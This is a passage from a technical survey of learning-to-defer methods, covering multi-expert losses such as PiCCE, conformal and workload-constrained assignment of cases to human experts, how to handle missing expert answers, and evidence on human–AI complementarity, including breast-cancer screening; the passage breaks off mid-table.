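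The paper keeps every cost between 0 and 1, so a wrong expert with a fee can't cost more than a wrong classifier. One way to do this is to set an expert's cost to the fee β, plus 1 − β if the expert is wrong. The system then defers when (1 − β)*a* is at least the classifier's top probability, where *a* is the expert's probability of being right. With a fee of 0.1, an expert who is right 85% of the time is treated as if right 76.5% of the time.

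The paper also bounds the system's excess error by the excess surrogate loss *u*. For cross-entropy, when the model family contains the ideal solution, the bound is √2 (*J* + 1)√*u*. To guarantee an error within one percentage point of the best possible, *u* must be at most about 0.0000125 with one expert and 0.0000005 with nine. Real systems may do much better than this, but the bound gets weaker with every expert the hospital adds.

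Developers who already have a classifier can extend the two-stage method of Mao and colleagues by learning one deferral score for each expert.

### Why more experts can make the classifier worse

Adding an expert never lowers the accuracy of the optimal rule, because the rule can ignore the new expert, but it can lower the accuracy of a trained system. *When More Experts Hurt* describes an ImageNet experiment with simulated experts in dog breeds. Each was right 88% of the time on five breeds of their own and 75% of the time on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Every new expert covered new breeds, so the pool as a whole kept improving. But as it grew from 4 to 20 experts, the system's error rose from 42.74% to 48.00% with the softmax loss and from 45.77% to 66.56% with one-vs-all. The experiment had no penalty for deferring, so the label smoothing that causes underfitting with one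 expert can't be responsible.

For the softmax, the researchers blame the shared divisor, which grows with the number of experts. Suppose ten radiologists are each right on 60% of the three-finding X-rays. The divisor is then 7, and the findings get shares of 0.071, 0.043 and 0.029. The gap between the two leading findings is 0.029, compared with 0.125 when there was one radiologist. As with label smoothing, the smaller gap makes it easier for a network with limited data to get their order wrong.

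The ratio between the findings is still 5 to 3, so the small gap can't be the full explanation. Montreuil and colleagues add one based on the gradients. On each training case, the softmax loss has one term for the label and one for every expert who was right. If six of eight experts are right, the loss has seven terms, and its gradient can be up to seven times as large as in ordinary training. Most experts tend to be right on easy cases, so training concentrates on those and neglects the cases where the choice between classifier and expert is close.

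Neither explanation fits one-vs-all, which degraded most. At the minimum of the loss, its label outputs equal the true probabilities however many experts there are, and each output has its own gradient. But the outputs share a network, and the expert outputs may use capacity that the label outputs need. This is a guess, since the experiments don't isolate the cause.

### Rewarding one expert per case

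If the best expert for each case were known, training could compare the classifier with that expert alone, and the divisor would never exceed 2. The best expert is unknown, and substituting the expert with the highest deferral score at that point in training fails because the loss then jumps. If two experts have nearly equal scores and only one of them is right, a tiny change in the scores can switch the chosen expert, making the whole expert term appear or vanish.

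The researchers' method, PiCCE (for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert"), first removes the experts who were wrong on the training case and then picks the highest score among the rest. With *ĵ* as that expert, the cross-entropy version is

$$L_{PiCCE}=-\log p_y-\log p_{\perp\hat{\jmath}}$$

and the second term is zero if every expert was wrong. The jump disappears, because two experts who are both right contribute the same amount when their scores tie. No case has more than two terms. The divisor at the minimum is 1 + *V*, where *V* is the probability that at least one expert is right. With the ten radiologists it is at most 2, so the gap between the two leading findings is at least 0.10.

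The table gives the system error in percent, averaged over three runs. The experts in the first two tasks are simulated. In the third, they are people who labelled microscope images of mouse bone.

| Task | Experts | Softmax | PiCCE, softmax | One-vs-all | PiCCE, one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dog experts | 4 | 42.74 | 42.10 | 45.77 | 42.41 |
| ImageNet, dog experts | 20 | 48.00 | 41.32 | 66.56 | 42.25 |
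| CIFAR-100, animal experts | 4 | 18.48 | 18.32 | 19.46 | 19.10 |
| CIFAR-100, animal experts | 20 | 21.13 | 18.11 | 22.91 | 18.63 |
| Mouse bone, human experts | 2 | 15.17 | 15.23 | 14.91 | 14.06 |
| Mouse bone, human experts | 8 | 16.72 | 13.35 | 16.72 | 13.03 |

PiCCE stops the damage in all three tasks. With eight human experts, its softmax version made fewer errors on the bone images than the ordinary softmax and labelled more of them itself (61% against 44%). In a fourth task, with slides of colon tissue, the softmax version's error still rose from 1.22% to 2.04% as the pool grew from two experts to eight, most of them simulated.

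### When the best expert isn't the one PiCCE picks

The proof that PiCCE is consistent assumes that adding the best expert to any group does more than adding any other expert to raise the chance that at least one member is right. This holds, for instance, if the best expert is at least as good as the others on every label, strictly better on one, and makes errors independently of them given the label. The researchers consider the assumption mild and note that PiCCE may still work without it.

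PiCCE can also choose the wrong expert. Suppose 100 X-rays look alike to the model, and the classifier is right on 30 of them. One specialist is right on 45 and another on a different 45. A generalist is right on 50, half from each specialist's group. The ordinary softmax loss would correctly rank the generalist first. PiCCE rewards one expert per image, and the two specialists together cover 90 images, so at PiCCE's minimum they share the top score and the generalist's score falls to zero. Leaving out the label term, the average loss is 1.30 for this solution and 1.57 for the best solution that ranks the generalist first. The system therefore defers to a specialist and makes 55 errors instead of 50.

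Montreuil and colleagues found a related problem during training. On each case, PiCCE's gradient lowers the score of every expert except the chosen one, even those who were also right. An expert who starts slightly ahead by chance gets chosen, moves further ahead and keeps being chosen. Montreuil and colleagues ran a synthetic test with a rare specialist. When several experts were right, PiCCE chose the specialist with probability 0, while the researchers' own loss did so with probability 0.994.

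That loss extends their separated design, which scores labels and experts independently. It averages the expert terms over the pool before applying the weight λ, so the experts' total weight stays fixed as the pool grows. On CIFAR-10 with 32 redundant simulated experts, the separated system was right on 91.9% of the pictures, a classifier alone on 90.8% and PiCCE on 85.9%. The multi-expert version of the loss with Ψ(*t*) = 1 − *t*, which had done well with one expert, reached 70.3%, and its classifier was right on only about 10%, which is chance level. This loss depends only on the combined share of all the correct options, so training with it never teaches the system to prefer one correct expert to another, and its gradient is weak when that share is small.

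The separated loss also has an error bound that, for a given *u*, doesn't grow with the number of experts *J* if the weight per expert, λ/*J*, stays fixed. But the surrogate loss is then a sum over all the experts, so equal errors in each expert's estimate make *u* grow with *J*, and the bound grows with it. On real data from a forest-cover task with five models as experts, the system reached 93.4% accuracy and its classifier 94.1%. If both figures cover all the cases, the system would have done better by never deferring.

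The two groups' results are hard to reconcile fully. PiCCE beat the older losses in its own tests, but it did worse than no deferral in a competing method's tests, where the experts were copies of one another and so extra experts added no new information. A developer can find out which situation applies by training the classifier alone and comparing it with the deferral system.

### Asking more than one expert

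Sometimes a second opinion is easy to get, for example when the system can message several doctors at once. Verma and colleagues use conformal inference to decide whom to ask. This technique uses held-out data to build a set that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, here 90%, without assuming the data follow a particular distribution. In their method, the set consists of experts, and the right answer is the best expert for the case.

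In the simple version, the system ranks the experts on each held-out case by estimated accuracy and adds up the estimates from the top until the list includes everyone who was right. The cut-off comes from the 90th percentile of these sums. For a new case, the system adds experts until the sum reaches the cut-off. One lucky guess by a poor expert extends a held-out case's list nearly to the end. These long lists raise the cut-off, so the system selects far too many experts for new cases.

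The improved version includes expert *j*, with estimated accuracy *s*_j, if

$$s_j+\beta\,(s_j-\kappa)>1-\lambda$$

where β, κ and λ are constants tuned on held-out data. Because the left side is linear in *s*_j, the test is simply a minimum accuracy of (1 − λ + βκ)/(1 + β). With κ = 0.7, β = 1 and λ = 0.1, the minimum is 0.8. Four doctors with estimates of 0.92, 0.88, 0.55 and 0.50 would give a set of two. On another image, all four might qualify.

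The doctors in the set then vote, and the majority answer is final. In tests on CIFAR-10 with ten simulated experts, when only one or two experts knew the answer, the conformal sets gave about 90% accuracy, while always asking the five top-ranked experts gave under 80%. With three or more, the two methods did equally well, since three knowledgeable experts form a majority of five.

The conformal guarantee covers whether the best expert is in the set, but the other experts in the set can still outvote that expert. If one doctor is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and two others 60%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than asking the best doctor alone. Weighting each doctor's vote by the logarithm of their odds of being right would solve this, because the best doctor's weight of 2.2 exceeds the others' combined 0.8. These weights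 require good accuracy estimates for every expert, and PiCCE's theorem gives one only for the best.

Fees determine how many opinions are worth having. Suppose each reading costs 0.03 and the doctors err independently on a yes-or-no question:

| Accuracy of each doctor | One reading | Three readings | Five readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Each entry in the table is the chance that the majority is wrong plus the fees. Three opinions are best for the harder images and one is best for the easier ones. Doctors who learned from the same textbook and look at the same blurry image tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain from more opinions is smaller than the table shows.

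Top-*k* deferral sends a case to the *k* most worthwhile experts and accounts for the number of experts during training. *One-Stage Top-$k$ Learning-to-Defer* (2025) presents a single loss that works for any *k* and a variant that chooses *k* for each case. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, this variant reached higher accuracy at a lower consultation cost. The system must still combine the experts' answers, and a crude vote can reduce accuracy even when the experts are well chosen.

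### When the best expert is busy

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) objects that the standard optimal rule sends every image to one radiologist if that radiologist is better than the model and all the colleagues on every image. Adding a penalty for deferring to each expert spreads the work somewhat, but developers usually fix the penalties during training, so they don't adjust when staff take days off or work different shifts. The paper therefore imposes workload limits when the system is in use.

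With limits, the cases compete for the same people, and the system has to assign a whole batch together. Let *a*_ij be the probability that decision-maker *j* is right on case *i*, with the classifier as decision-maker 0, and let *z*_ij be 1 if *j* gets the case. The system solves

$$\text{maximise}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{j}a_{ij}z_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_j z_{ij}=1\;\text{for every case},\quad\sum_i z_{ij}\le b_j\;\text{for every expert}$$

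where *b*_j is the number of cases expert *j* can take.

Suppose two doctors can each read one more image. Doctor A is right with probability 0.95 on the first image and 0.90 on the second, and doctor B with probability 0.90 and 0.60. Sending the first image to A, who reads it more accurately, leaves the second to B, and the expected number of errors is 0.45. Sending the first to B and the second to A lowers it to 0.20, because accuracy falls by 5 percentage points on the first image but rises by 30 on the second.

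A fee for A's time can produce the same assignment. With any fee between 0.05 and 0.30, the ordinary rule sends the first image to B and the second to A. A workload limit therefore has the same effect as a fee for using a busy expert, but the right fee depends on that day's cases and staff, so it can't be set in advance during training. Assignment is harder still when cases arrive one at a time and nobody knows what comes next, and queues become a problem too.

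DeCCaF, a system by Alves and colleagues, has three parts. A classifier estimates the label probabilities. A second model, covering the whole team, takes a case and an expert's identity and estimates the probability that this expert is right. It can be trained with only one expert's answer per past case. A constraint-programming solver, a general tool for optimising under rules, then assigns the batch of cases. The system can weight errors differently, so a missed fraud can count for more than a wrongly blocked purchase.

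DeCCaF was tested on financial fraud alerts with many teams of nine simulated analysts, each with an individual workload limit. Its misclassification cost was 8.4% lower on average than the baselines', and in every scenario it did about as well as they did or significantly better. The analysts were simulated because there are hardly any large public data sets with several people's decisions. Their errors depended on the features of each case. This is more realistic than simulating an expert who knows some classes perfectly, but it still gives the team model a pattern that it can learn from those features.

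The solver needs good accuracy estimates for the second- and third-best experts on every case, and a loss that ranks only the best expert correctly doesn't provide them. In the example above, A is the best reader of both images, but finding the better plan requires knowing that B is right 90% of the time on the first. Losses that estimate each expert's accuracy separately, such as one-vs-all or the separated design, are therefore the natural choice for a hospital with limited staff.

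### Choosing what to show the expert

The rule so far treats the information each expert sees as fixed. A hospital can also fetch a patient's earlier scan for the doctor or pass along the model's answer. *Expert-conditional advice* is extra information chosen to suit the person who receives the case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) includes the choice of advice in the deferral problem.

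The system has to choose the expert together with the information to give that expert. Suppose that on a certain type of image, doctor A is right 85% of the time without the earlier scan and 87% with it, while doctor B is right 80% of the time without it and 95% with it. Each error adds a loss of 1, and fetching the scan adds 0.05. A system that first picks the doctor who is more accurate without the scan chooses A, then skips the scan because it would reduce A's error rate by only 0.02. Its average loss is 0.15 per image, compared with 0.10 for sending B the image with the scan.

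The optimal rule keeps its form if each pair of an expert and a package of information counts as a separate expert with its own accuracy and fee. However, the number of pairs grows quickly. Three optional items of information make eight possible packages, so five doctors give 40 pairs. Training requires data on how often each doctor is right with each package, but ordinary records cover only the package the doctor actually had.

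## How many human answers does training need?

The loss functions for one or several experts contain a term for whether each expert was right on each training case, so standard training needs every expert to answer every case. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, give 50 cases as an average day's work for a radiologist. At that pace, one radiologist would need 200 working days to read 10,000 X-rays, and a department of twenty would need 4,000 working days in total, even though the hospital already knows the true findings. A radiologist who joined later would have to read the same 10,000 X-rays.

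Staged training uses the experts' answers only to learn the deferral rule, and for this it only matters whether each answer was right. If a radiologist's mistakes follow some pattern in the images, a sample of answers may be enough to learn the pattern.

### Filling in answers from a sample

Mozannar and Sontag trained a network on a small set of cases the expert had answered to predict whether the expert errs. They used its predictions to mark the expert as right or wrong on the other cases, then trained on all the cases with the cross-entropy surrogate.

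They tested this on CIFAR-10H, which adds about fifty crowd workers' labels to each of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10. Their simulated annotator answered each picture by drawing one of its labels at random. It was right 95.22% of the time overall, with accuracy ranging from 91.0% on cats to 97.8% on horses. They trained on 5,000 of these pictures with an answer and 50,000 other pictures without one, then evaluated on the remaining 5,000 test pictures. The results are averages over ten random splits, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

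| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier accuracy on kept pictures | Annotator accuracy on deferred pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled-in answers | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| Training without answers, then fine-tuning on the answered pictures | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% | 92.8% |
| Confidence comparison | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% | 91.2% |

Confidence comparison was slightly less accurate than the annotator alone, though it sent the annotator only a fifth of the pictures. Filling in the answers was about one point more accurate than the annotator but sent almost half the pictures to a person, so the two systems were not compared at equal workload. The gain came from the pictures the classifier kept, on which the annotator would have been right about 97.1% of the time. Nobody had labelled the 50,000 training pictures in this way, so the experiment cannot show how much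 accuracy was lost by filling in the answers. The answers came from real people, but an annotator drawn from a crowd has no personal habits, and a real colleague might have stronger or odder weaknesses.

*Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023) used far fewer answers. The method first trains a network on the true labels of all the cases, which teaches it to turn each image into a list of features useful for the task. A small model then learns from these features to predict whether the expert is right. It also learns from images the expert hasn't answered. When it makes a confident prediction for one of these, it is trained to make the same prediction for a distorted copy. Finally, the method fills in the expert's missing answers. Where the model predicts a mistake, the method fills in a random wrong label, because some deferral algorithms need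 a label rather than a right-or-wrong mark.

They tested the method on CIFAR-100 pictures sorted into 20 broad classes, with simulated experts who knew either 60 or 90 of the 100 finer classes. With six expert answers per broad class, or 120 answers for 40,000 training pictures, the system reached about 99% of the accuracy it had with all the answers. They also used the real answers of one radiologist, who had judged 2,350 chest X-rays for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. With 12 of those answers, the system again reached about 99% of its full-data accuracy, and it was more accurate than either the radiologist or the classifier alone.

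A system that reaches 99% of the accuracy it would have with all the answers can still lose much of the gain from deferral. If the radiologist alone is right on 90% of images and the system trained on all the answers is right on 93%, then 99% of 93% is 92.1%, and nearly a third of the gain is lost. Twelve answers also give little information about where a good radiologist fails, because someone who is right nine times in ten makes about one mistake in twelve readings. The method may mostly have learned that the radiologist is usually right. Its scores on the stronger simulated expert are consistent with this. After 40 answers, two versions of the predictor scored 0.924 and 0.948 on F0.5, which combines precision and recall and gives precision more weight. If right answers are the positive class, a predictor that called every answer right would score 0.92 for an expert with 90% accuracy.

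Hemmer and colleagues also checked whether filled-in answers made the system less fair, and concluded that they did not systematically do so. The accuracy gap between male and female patients shrank for two of the three deferral algorithms they tried, but the gap between age groups widened for all three, by 0.8 to 2.6 points.

### How a wrong answer reaches the deferral rule

Let *a* be the expert's true accuracy on some kind of case. Suppose the filling-in marks a share *u* of the expert's wrong answers as right, and a share *v* of the right answers as wrong. The accuracy that the training data then show is

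$$\tilde a=a(1-v)+(1-a)u$$

If nearly all the answers are filled in, the system learns to defer when the expert's apparent accuracy *ã*, rather than the true accuracy *a*, is at least the classifier's top probability. For a radiologist with *a* = 0.70, *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.05, *ã* is 0.815. A classifier that is right 75% of the time should keep these images, but the system defers them and makes five more errors per hundred images. Adding unanswered images doesn't help, because their answers are filled in with the same error rates.

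Even a perfect predictor of the expert's errors can cause this problem if it gives only a yes or a no. Suppose a radiologist is right on 60% of a group of images that look alike. The predictor correctly finds that "right" is the likelier outcome and writes it down for all of them. The training data now contain a radiologist who never errs on such images, and the system defers them even if the classifier is right 95% of the time. It makes 40 errors per hundred instead of 5. Both Mozannar and Sontag's method and that of Hemmer and colleagues fill in yes-or-no marks. A simple repair is to put the estimated accuracy *â* into the loss in place of the mark:

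$$-\log p_y(x)-\hat a(x)\log p_\perp(x)$$

The loss is linear in the mark, so if *â* is accurate, the average loss has the same minimum as it would with real answers. Tests with simulated experts can easily miss the rounding problem when the expert is always right on some classes and nearly always wrong on others, because rounding barely changes accuracies close to 1 or 0.

### Treating missing answers as unknowns

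Nguyen and colleagues warn that when one model fills in the answers and another trains on them, the second may amplify the first one's errors. They train everything together with expectation–maximisation, a standard method for data with missing parts. Each expert has a model that gives the probability of each possible answer, and a gating model gives the probability that each expert, or the classifier, should decide the case. Training alternates between two steps:

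1. The E-step uses the current models and the true label to estimate, for each case, the probabilities of the missing answers and of each possible decision-maker.
2. The M-step refits all the models to these probabilities and to the answers that the experts really gave.

The missing answers stay probabilities throughout, which avoids rounding, and the method revises them as the models improve. They can still be too favorable to the expert. The method treats the true label as if the chosen decision-maker had produced it. If *w* is the E-step's probability that this expert is the right one for the case, the estimate for a missing answer *t* is

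$$q(t)\;\propto\;P(t\mid x)\,P(y\mid t)^{w}$$

Suppose the model of a radiologist gives a 0.6 chance of a right answer on a yes-or-no finding, *w* is 0.2, and *P(y | t)* is 0.99 for a right answer and 0.01 for a wrong one. The estimated chance that the missing answer was right then rises to 0.79, and the M-step fits the model partly to this higher number. Real answers counteract this, so the risk is greatest where there are few of them.

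In their tests, Nguyen and colleagues deleted answers at random and scored each method by its average accuracy over all levels of coverage, multiplied by 100. The table shows the scores when 70% of the answers were missing. "Skipping" means training on each case with only the experts who answered it.

| Task | Experts | All answers | Expectation–maximisation | Skipping | Filled-in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
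| CIFAR-100 | 2 simulated | 75.38 | 71.19 | 67.68 | 66.52 |
| Colon tissue | 2 human | 89.49 | 88.41 | 87.09 | 86.92 |
| Mouse bone | 8 human | 79.58 | 83.10 | 81.31 | 82.55 |

Expectation–maximisation did best in all three tasks. On CIFAR-100, filling in missing answers did worse than skipping them because the simulated experts' mistakes were random label flips, which similar pictures need not share. Scores on the mouse-bone task were higher when some answers were missing than when none were, so we can't use this task to measure how much missing answers hurt performance. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the experts' accuracies differed between the training and test pictures, and that the system came to prefer a different expert when answers were missing.

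The gaps in hospitals' records of expert answers aren't random. If senior radiologists read the difficult scans, a method that assumes random gaps would underrate them on easy scans, unless the model can tell from the images which scans are difficult. True outcomes can be missing for similar reasons, which causes a separate problem. The method also needs a separate model for each expert, so memory use and training time grow with the number of experts.

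### Choosing which answers to collect

A hospital may need far fewer readings from a radiologist if it chooses which images to send instead of sending them at random. Suppose the radiologist is always right about spots above a certain size and always wrong about smaller ones. Each reading of a spot in the middle of the range where that size could lie halves the range, so seven readings locate it to within 1% of the full range of sizes. With randomly chosen spots, it would take about 200 readings.

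Charusaie and colleagues generalised this idea in an algorithm called Disagreement on Disagreements. It starts with a set of candidate descriptions of where the expert errs and asks the expert only about cases on which the candidates disagree. After each batch of answers, it discards every candidate that an answer contradicts. It then uses a surviving candidate to fill in the remaining answers and trains the classifier and the rule on the result. For a target error ε, the number of answers grows in proportion to log(1/ε), compared with (1/ε²) log(1/ε) in their analysis of randomly chosen cases. Lowering the target from 10% to 1% therefore doubles the number of answers for the algorithm and multiplies it by 200 for random choice.

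The proof assumes that one of the candidates describes the expert's errors perfectly and that some classifier and deferral rule together make no errors. Real radiologists are less consistent than this, and if a tired one misreads a single large spot, the algorithm permanently discards the true boundary. The algorithm also doesn't use the classifier to choose questions, so it may use up answers on images that the system would never defer. Charusaie and colleagues tested it only on artificial data with one feature and a simulated expert, where it needed fewer answers than staged or joint training to reach a similar error.

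With several experts, the system must choose whom to ask as well as which cases to ask about. The method in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) keeps a set of candidate deferral rules for a fixed classifier. For each case, it picks one expert at random and queries that expert with a probability equal to the largest disagreement among the candidates about the expert's term in the loss. Each answer is weighted in training by the inverse of its chance of being collected, which keeps the average loss unbiased. With four experts and a query probability of 0.5, that chance is one in eight, so the answer counts eight times. The method is also meant for cases where the experts are large language models, which are expensive to query.

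On ten public data sets, the method came close to the accuracy of standard training while making 35–40% of the usual queries on tasks with two classes, and under 30% on tasks with more. Much of the reduction comes from asking at most one expert about each case. The experiments had one simulated expert per class, so this limit alone cuts the queries to 50% with two experts and to about 4% with 26. The researchers compared their method only with asking every expert about every case. A comparison with asking one random expert per case would show how much the choice of cases adds. Each simulated expert was always right on one class and guessed on the others, which is easy to learn from few answers.

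### An expert the system has never seen

A hospital can't retrain its system whenever a temporary doctor arrives for a week. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor and colleagues (2024) proposed training the rule on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a small set of that person's answers. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to learn from a few examples. In *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025) object that when the earlier method has no answers from the new person, it treats that person as a typical expert. Their Bayesian alternative can start from prior knowledge, for instance that the newcomer is a heart specialist.

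According to its abstract on the paper index Wizwand, identity-free deferral hides class names from the deferral rule. If all the radiologists in training happened to be good at reading hearts, a rule that knows which class is "heart" might send heart images to a newcomer who reads them badly. Without the names, the rule must rely on the newcomer's own answers. According to the abstract, the method gets better results than others with unseen experts on medical images and ImageNet-16H, and uses fewer annotations. *No Need for Learning to Defer* (2025) bases deferral on conformal prediction instead of training a deferral rule.

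Ten answers can be too few to tell whether an expert is more accurate than the classifier. Suppose that past radiologists were right on about 80% of some kind of image, and that the hospital counts this history as ten readings, eight of them right. A newcomer who reads ten such images and gets *k* right then has an estimated accuracy of (8 + *k*)/20. If the classifier is right on 68% of them, the system defers when the newcomer gets at least six right. A newcomer whose true accuracy is 80% passes this test 97% of the time, but one whose true accuracy is 60% still passes 63% of the time. Each hundred images deferred to the weaker newcomer then lead to an average of eight more errors than the classifier would make. With thirty readings instead of ten, the weaker newcomer passes only 29% of the time, but a hospital that distinguishes ten kinds of image would need 300 readings from each newcomer.

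## How well do human–AI teams with learned deferral perform?

A hospital gains from a deferral rule only if the radiologist and the classifier together do better than either would alone. Researchers call this **complementarity**. Let *C* be the coverage, *p*_K and *a*_K the accuracy of the classifier and the expert on the cases the classifier keeps, and *p*_D and *a*_D their accuracy on the deferred set. Then

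$$\text{system}-\text{expert}=C\,(p_K-a_K),\qquad \text{system}-\text{classifier}=(1-C)\,(a_D-p_D)$$

Complementarity requires the team to outperform both the classifier and the expert. The classifier must therefore be better on some cases and the expert on others, and the deferral rule must tell these cases apart. When Mozannar and Sontag filled in missing human answers on CIFAR-10H, the system beat the annotator by about one percentage point. The published results don't include the classifier's accuracy on the deferred images, so it is unclear whether the system also beat the classifier.

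### Recorded answers from real people

In most tests with real people, participants label a set of cases once, with no deferral system present, and researchers look up the recorded answer whenever their rule defers. Mozannar and colleagues compared seven methods this way on five data sets. They tested on a fifth of the cases and repeated each run with five different splits.

The table gives system accuracy for four of the methods. The confidence threshold defers whenever the classifier's top probability falls below one cut-off, which the researchers chose to maximise system accuracy on validation data. Unlike the other three methods, it doesn't use the human's record of right and wrong answers on individual cases.

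| Task | Confidence threshold | Confidence comparison | Cross-entropy surrogate | New surrogate, mixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 67.8% | 67.7% | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| Hate speech | 92.6% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 87.5% | 86.8% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
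| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 80.9% | 79.2% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 75.6% | 74.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Chest X-ray, collapsed lung | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| Chest X-ray, airspace opacity | 89.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

The confidence threshold scored best of the seven methods on four of the nine tasks, and the new surrogate scored best on three. Their averages over the nine tasks differ by less than 0.1 points. Many gaps are also too small to trust. For example, ImageNet-16H has about 1,200 pictures, so each test covers about 240, and one point of accuracy is two or three pictures.

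These results give little evidence that modelling a person's errors works better than simply knowing when the classifier is unsure. This may be partly because "the human" in the data is often a different person from one case to the next. In ImageNet-16H, as Nalisnick and colleagues note, 145 people together gave about six answers per picture. A deferral rule can learn that people often misclassify very noisy pictures, but the classifier probably does too. A rule might learn more from one radiologist with stable habits.

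Mozannar and colleagues report that the system often beat both the human and the classifier, and that accuracy often peaked at a coverage strictly between 0 and 1. These peaks are optimistic because they come from accuracy curves drawn by varying the cut-off on the test set, whereas a hospital would have to choose its cut-off before seeing the answers. On two other chest X-ray conditions, no method beat the radiologist, and the new surrogate learned to defer. On collapsed lung, four of the seven methods scored exactly 97.8%, as they would if all four had sent every image to the same decision-maker.

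The true labels for hate speech and chest X-rays also make the human look better than labels from a separate panel would. The human answer is drawn at random from several annotators, and the true label is the consensus of those same annotators, so each one helps set the standard they are measured against. Suppose three annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each agrees with the majority of the three 84% of the time, but would agree with the majority of a separate panel of three only 74% of the time. The rule may therefore defer too often.

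### Why simulated experts give larger gains

In Mozannar and Sontag's hate-speech test, which used a simulated expert, the gains were several times larger. The classifier alone was 88.26% accurate. With an expert who was 89.76% accurate, the system trained with the joint loss reached 93.36%, 3.6 points above the expert alone. With an expert who was 84.28% accurate overall but less accurate on African-American English, the system still beat the classifier by more than 4 points. Even with an expert who was only 80.4% accurate, it reached 90.42%.

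The simulated expert's mistakes depended only on a tweet's dialect and chance, so hard tweets were no harder for the expert than easy ones. Suppose 800 of 1,000 tweets are easy and 200 are hard, and the classifier is right on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, or 88% overall. The table compares two experts who are each right on 90% of all tweets.

| Expert | Accuracy on easy tweets | Accuracy on hard tweets | Best system accuracy |
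|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Errors concentrated on hard tweets | 97% | 62% | 90% |

The second expert is slightly better than the classifier on both kinds of case, so the best rule defers every case to the expert. Real annotators probably fall somewhere between the two experts.

The same pattern appears in image classification. On CIFAR-100, the classifier alone was right on 79.28% of images. One simulated expert was right 94% of the time on 90 of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest, so it would be right on about 85% of images overall. With this expert, the system reached 91.81%. With an expert who was right 94% of the time on all 100 classes, the system reached 94.59%, about half a point more than the expert alone. The gain was larger with the first expert because the system could tell from the image when that expert was likely to be wrong.

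Tests with simulated experts show that a method can exploit complementary strengths when they exist, and researchers can vary those strengths. But these tests, including those by Verma and colleagues on galaxy pictures, can't show that real doctors or moderators have such strengths.

### Breast-cancer screening

The most prominent medical evidence concerns CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues present in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. CoDoC learns when to accept a diagnostic model's output and when to fall back on the clinic's usual procedure. The expert is therefore a whole procedure. In UK breast screening, two people read each mammogram and arbitration settles their disagreements.

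Google DeepMind (2023) reports that, on a large set of de-identified UK mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual double reading, at the same rate of missed cancers. It also cut clinicians' workload by 66%. If double reading recalled 40 healthy women per 1,000 for further tests, a 25% reduction would bring that down to 30. If a deferred mammogram takes as much work as any other, a 66% cut in workload means a coverage of about two thirds. Deferred mammograms are probably harder and need arbitration more often, so the coverage was probably higher.

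This comparison is more informative than system accuracy because it holds the rate of missed cancers fixed. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that recalled nobody would be 99.2% accurate while missing every cancer. The researchers also tested CoDoC on tuberculosis screening and report that in both settings it improved on clinicians alone and on the model alone.

CoDoC's results come from recorded decisions, and Google DeepMind describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The clinicians read the mammograms during ordinary screening, in which most women are healthy. Under CoDoC, they would receive about a third of the cases or fewer, with more difficult ones among them, and might read them differently. The records may also omit cancers that the usual procedure missed. The evidence supports the claim that screening clinicians and a diagnostic model had complementary strengths on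 past cases, but it comes from the system's developers. There appears to be no published prospective trial in which clinicians work with a learned deferral rule and researchers follow the patients. Such a trial would also avoid some of the causal problems of judging a deployed system from its own records.

### No free lunch

All these systems learn from records of where each team member goes wrong. These records would still be useful if the doctor and the model both gave calibrated probabilities. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no useful fixed formula for combining such probabilities is safe in every setting.

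The theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which two or more agents each give a calibrated probability. A collaboration strategy is a fixed function that turns these probabilities into one answer, for instance by averaging them or following the most confident agent. Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if, in every possible population of cases, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate agent. They proved that every reliable strategy always follows the same agent, with two exceptions. It may depart from that agent when another agent is certain, giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1. When the chosen agent's probability is one half, it may give either answer, as long as it always gives the same one.

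The following example with 320 patients uses the construction in their proof. The strategy is to follow whichever of the two is more confident, meaning the one whose predicted probability is further from one half.

| Patients | Truth | Model's probability of illness | Doctor's probability of illness | Answer of the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | healthy | 0.80 | 0.25 | ill (wrong) |
| 120 | ill | 0.80 | 1 | ill |
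| 10 | ill | 1 | 0.25 | ill |
| 30 | healthy | 0.25 | 0.80 | ill (wrong) |
| 120 | ill | 1 | 0.80 | ill |
| 10 | ill | 0.25 | 1 | ill |

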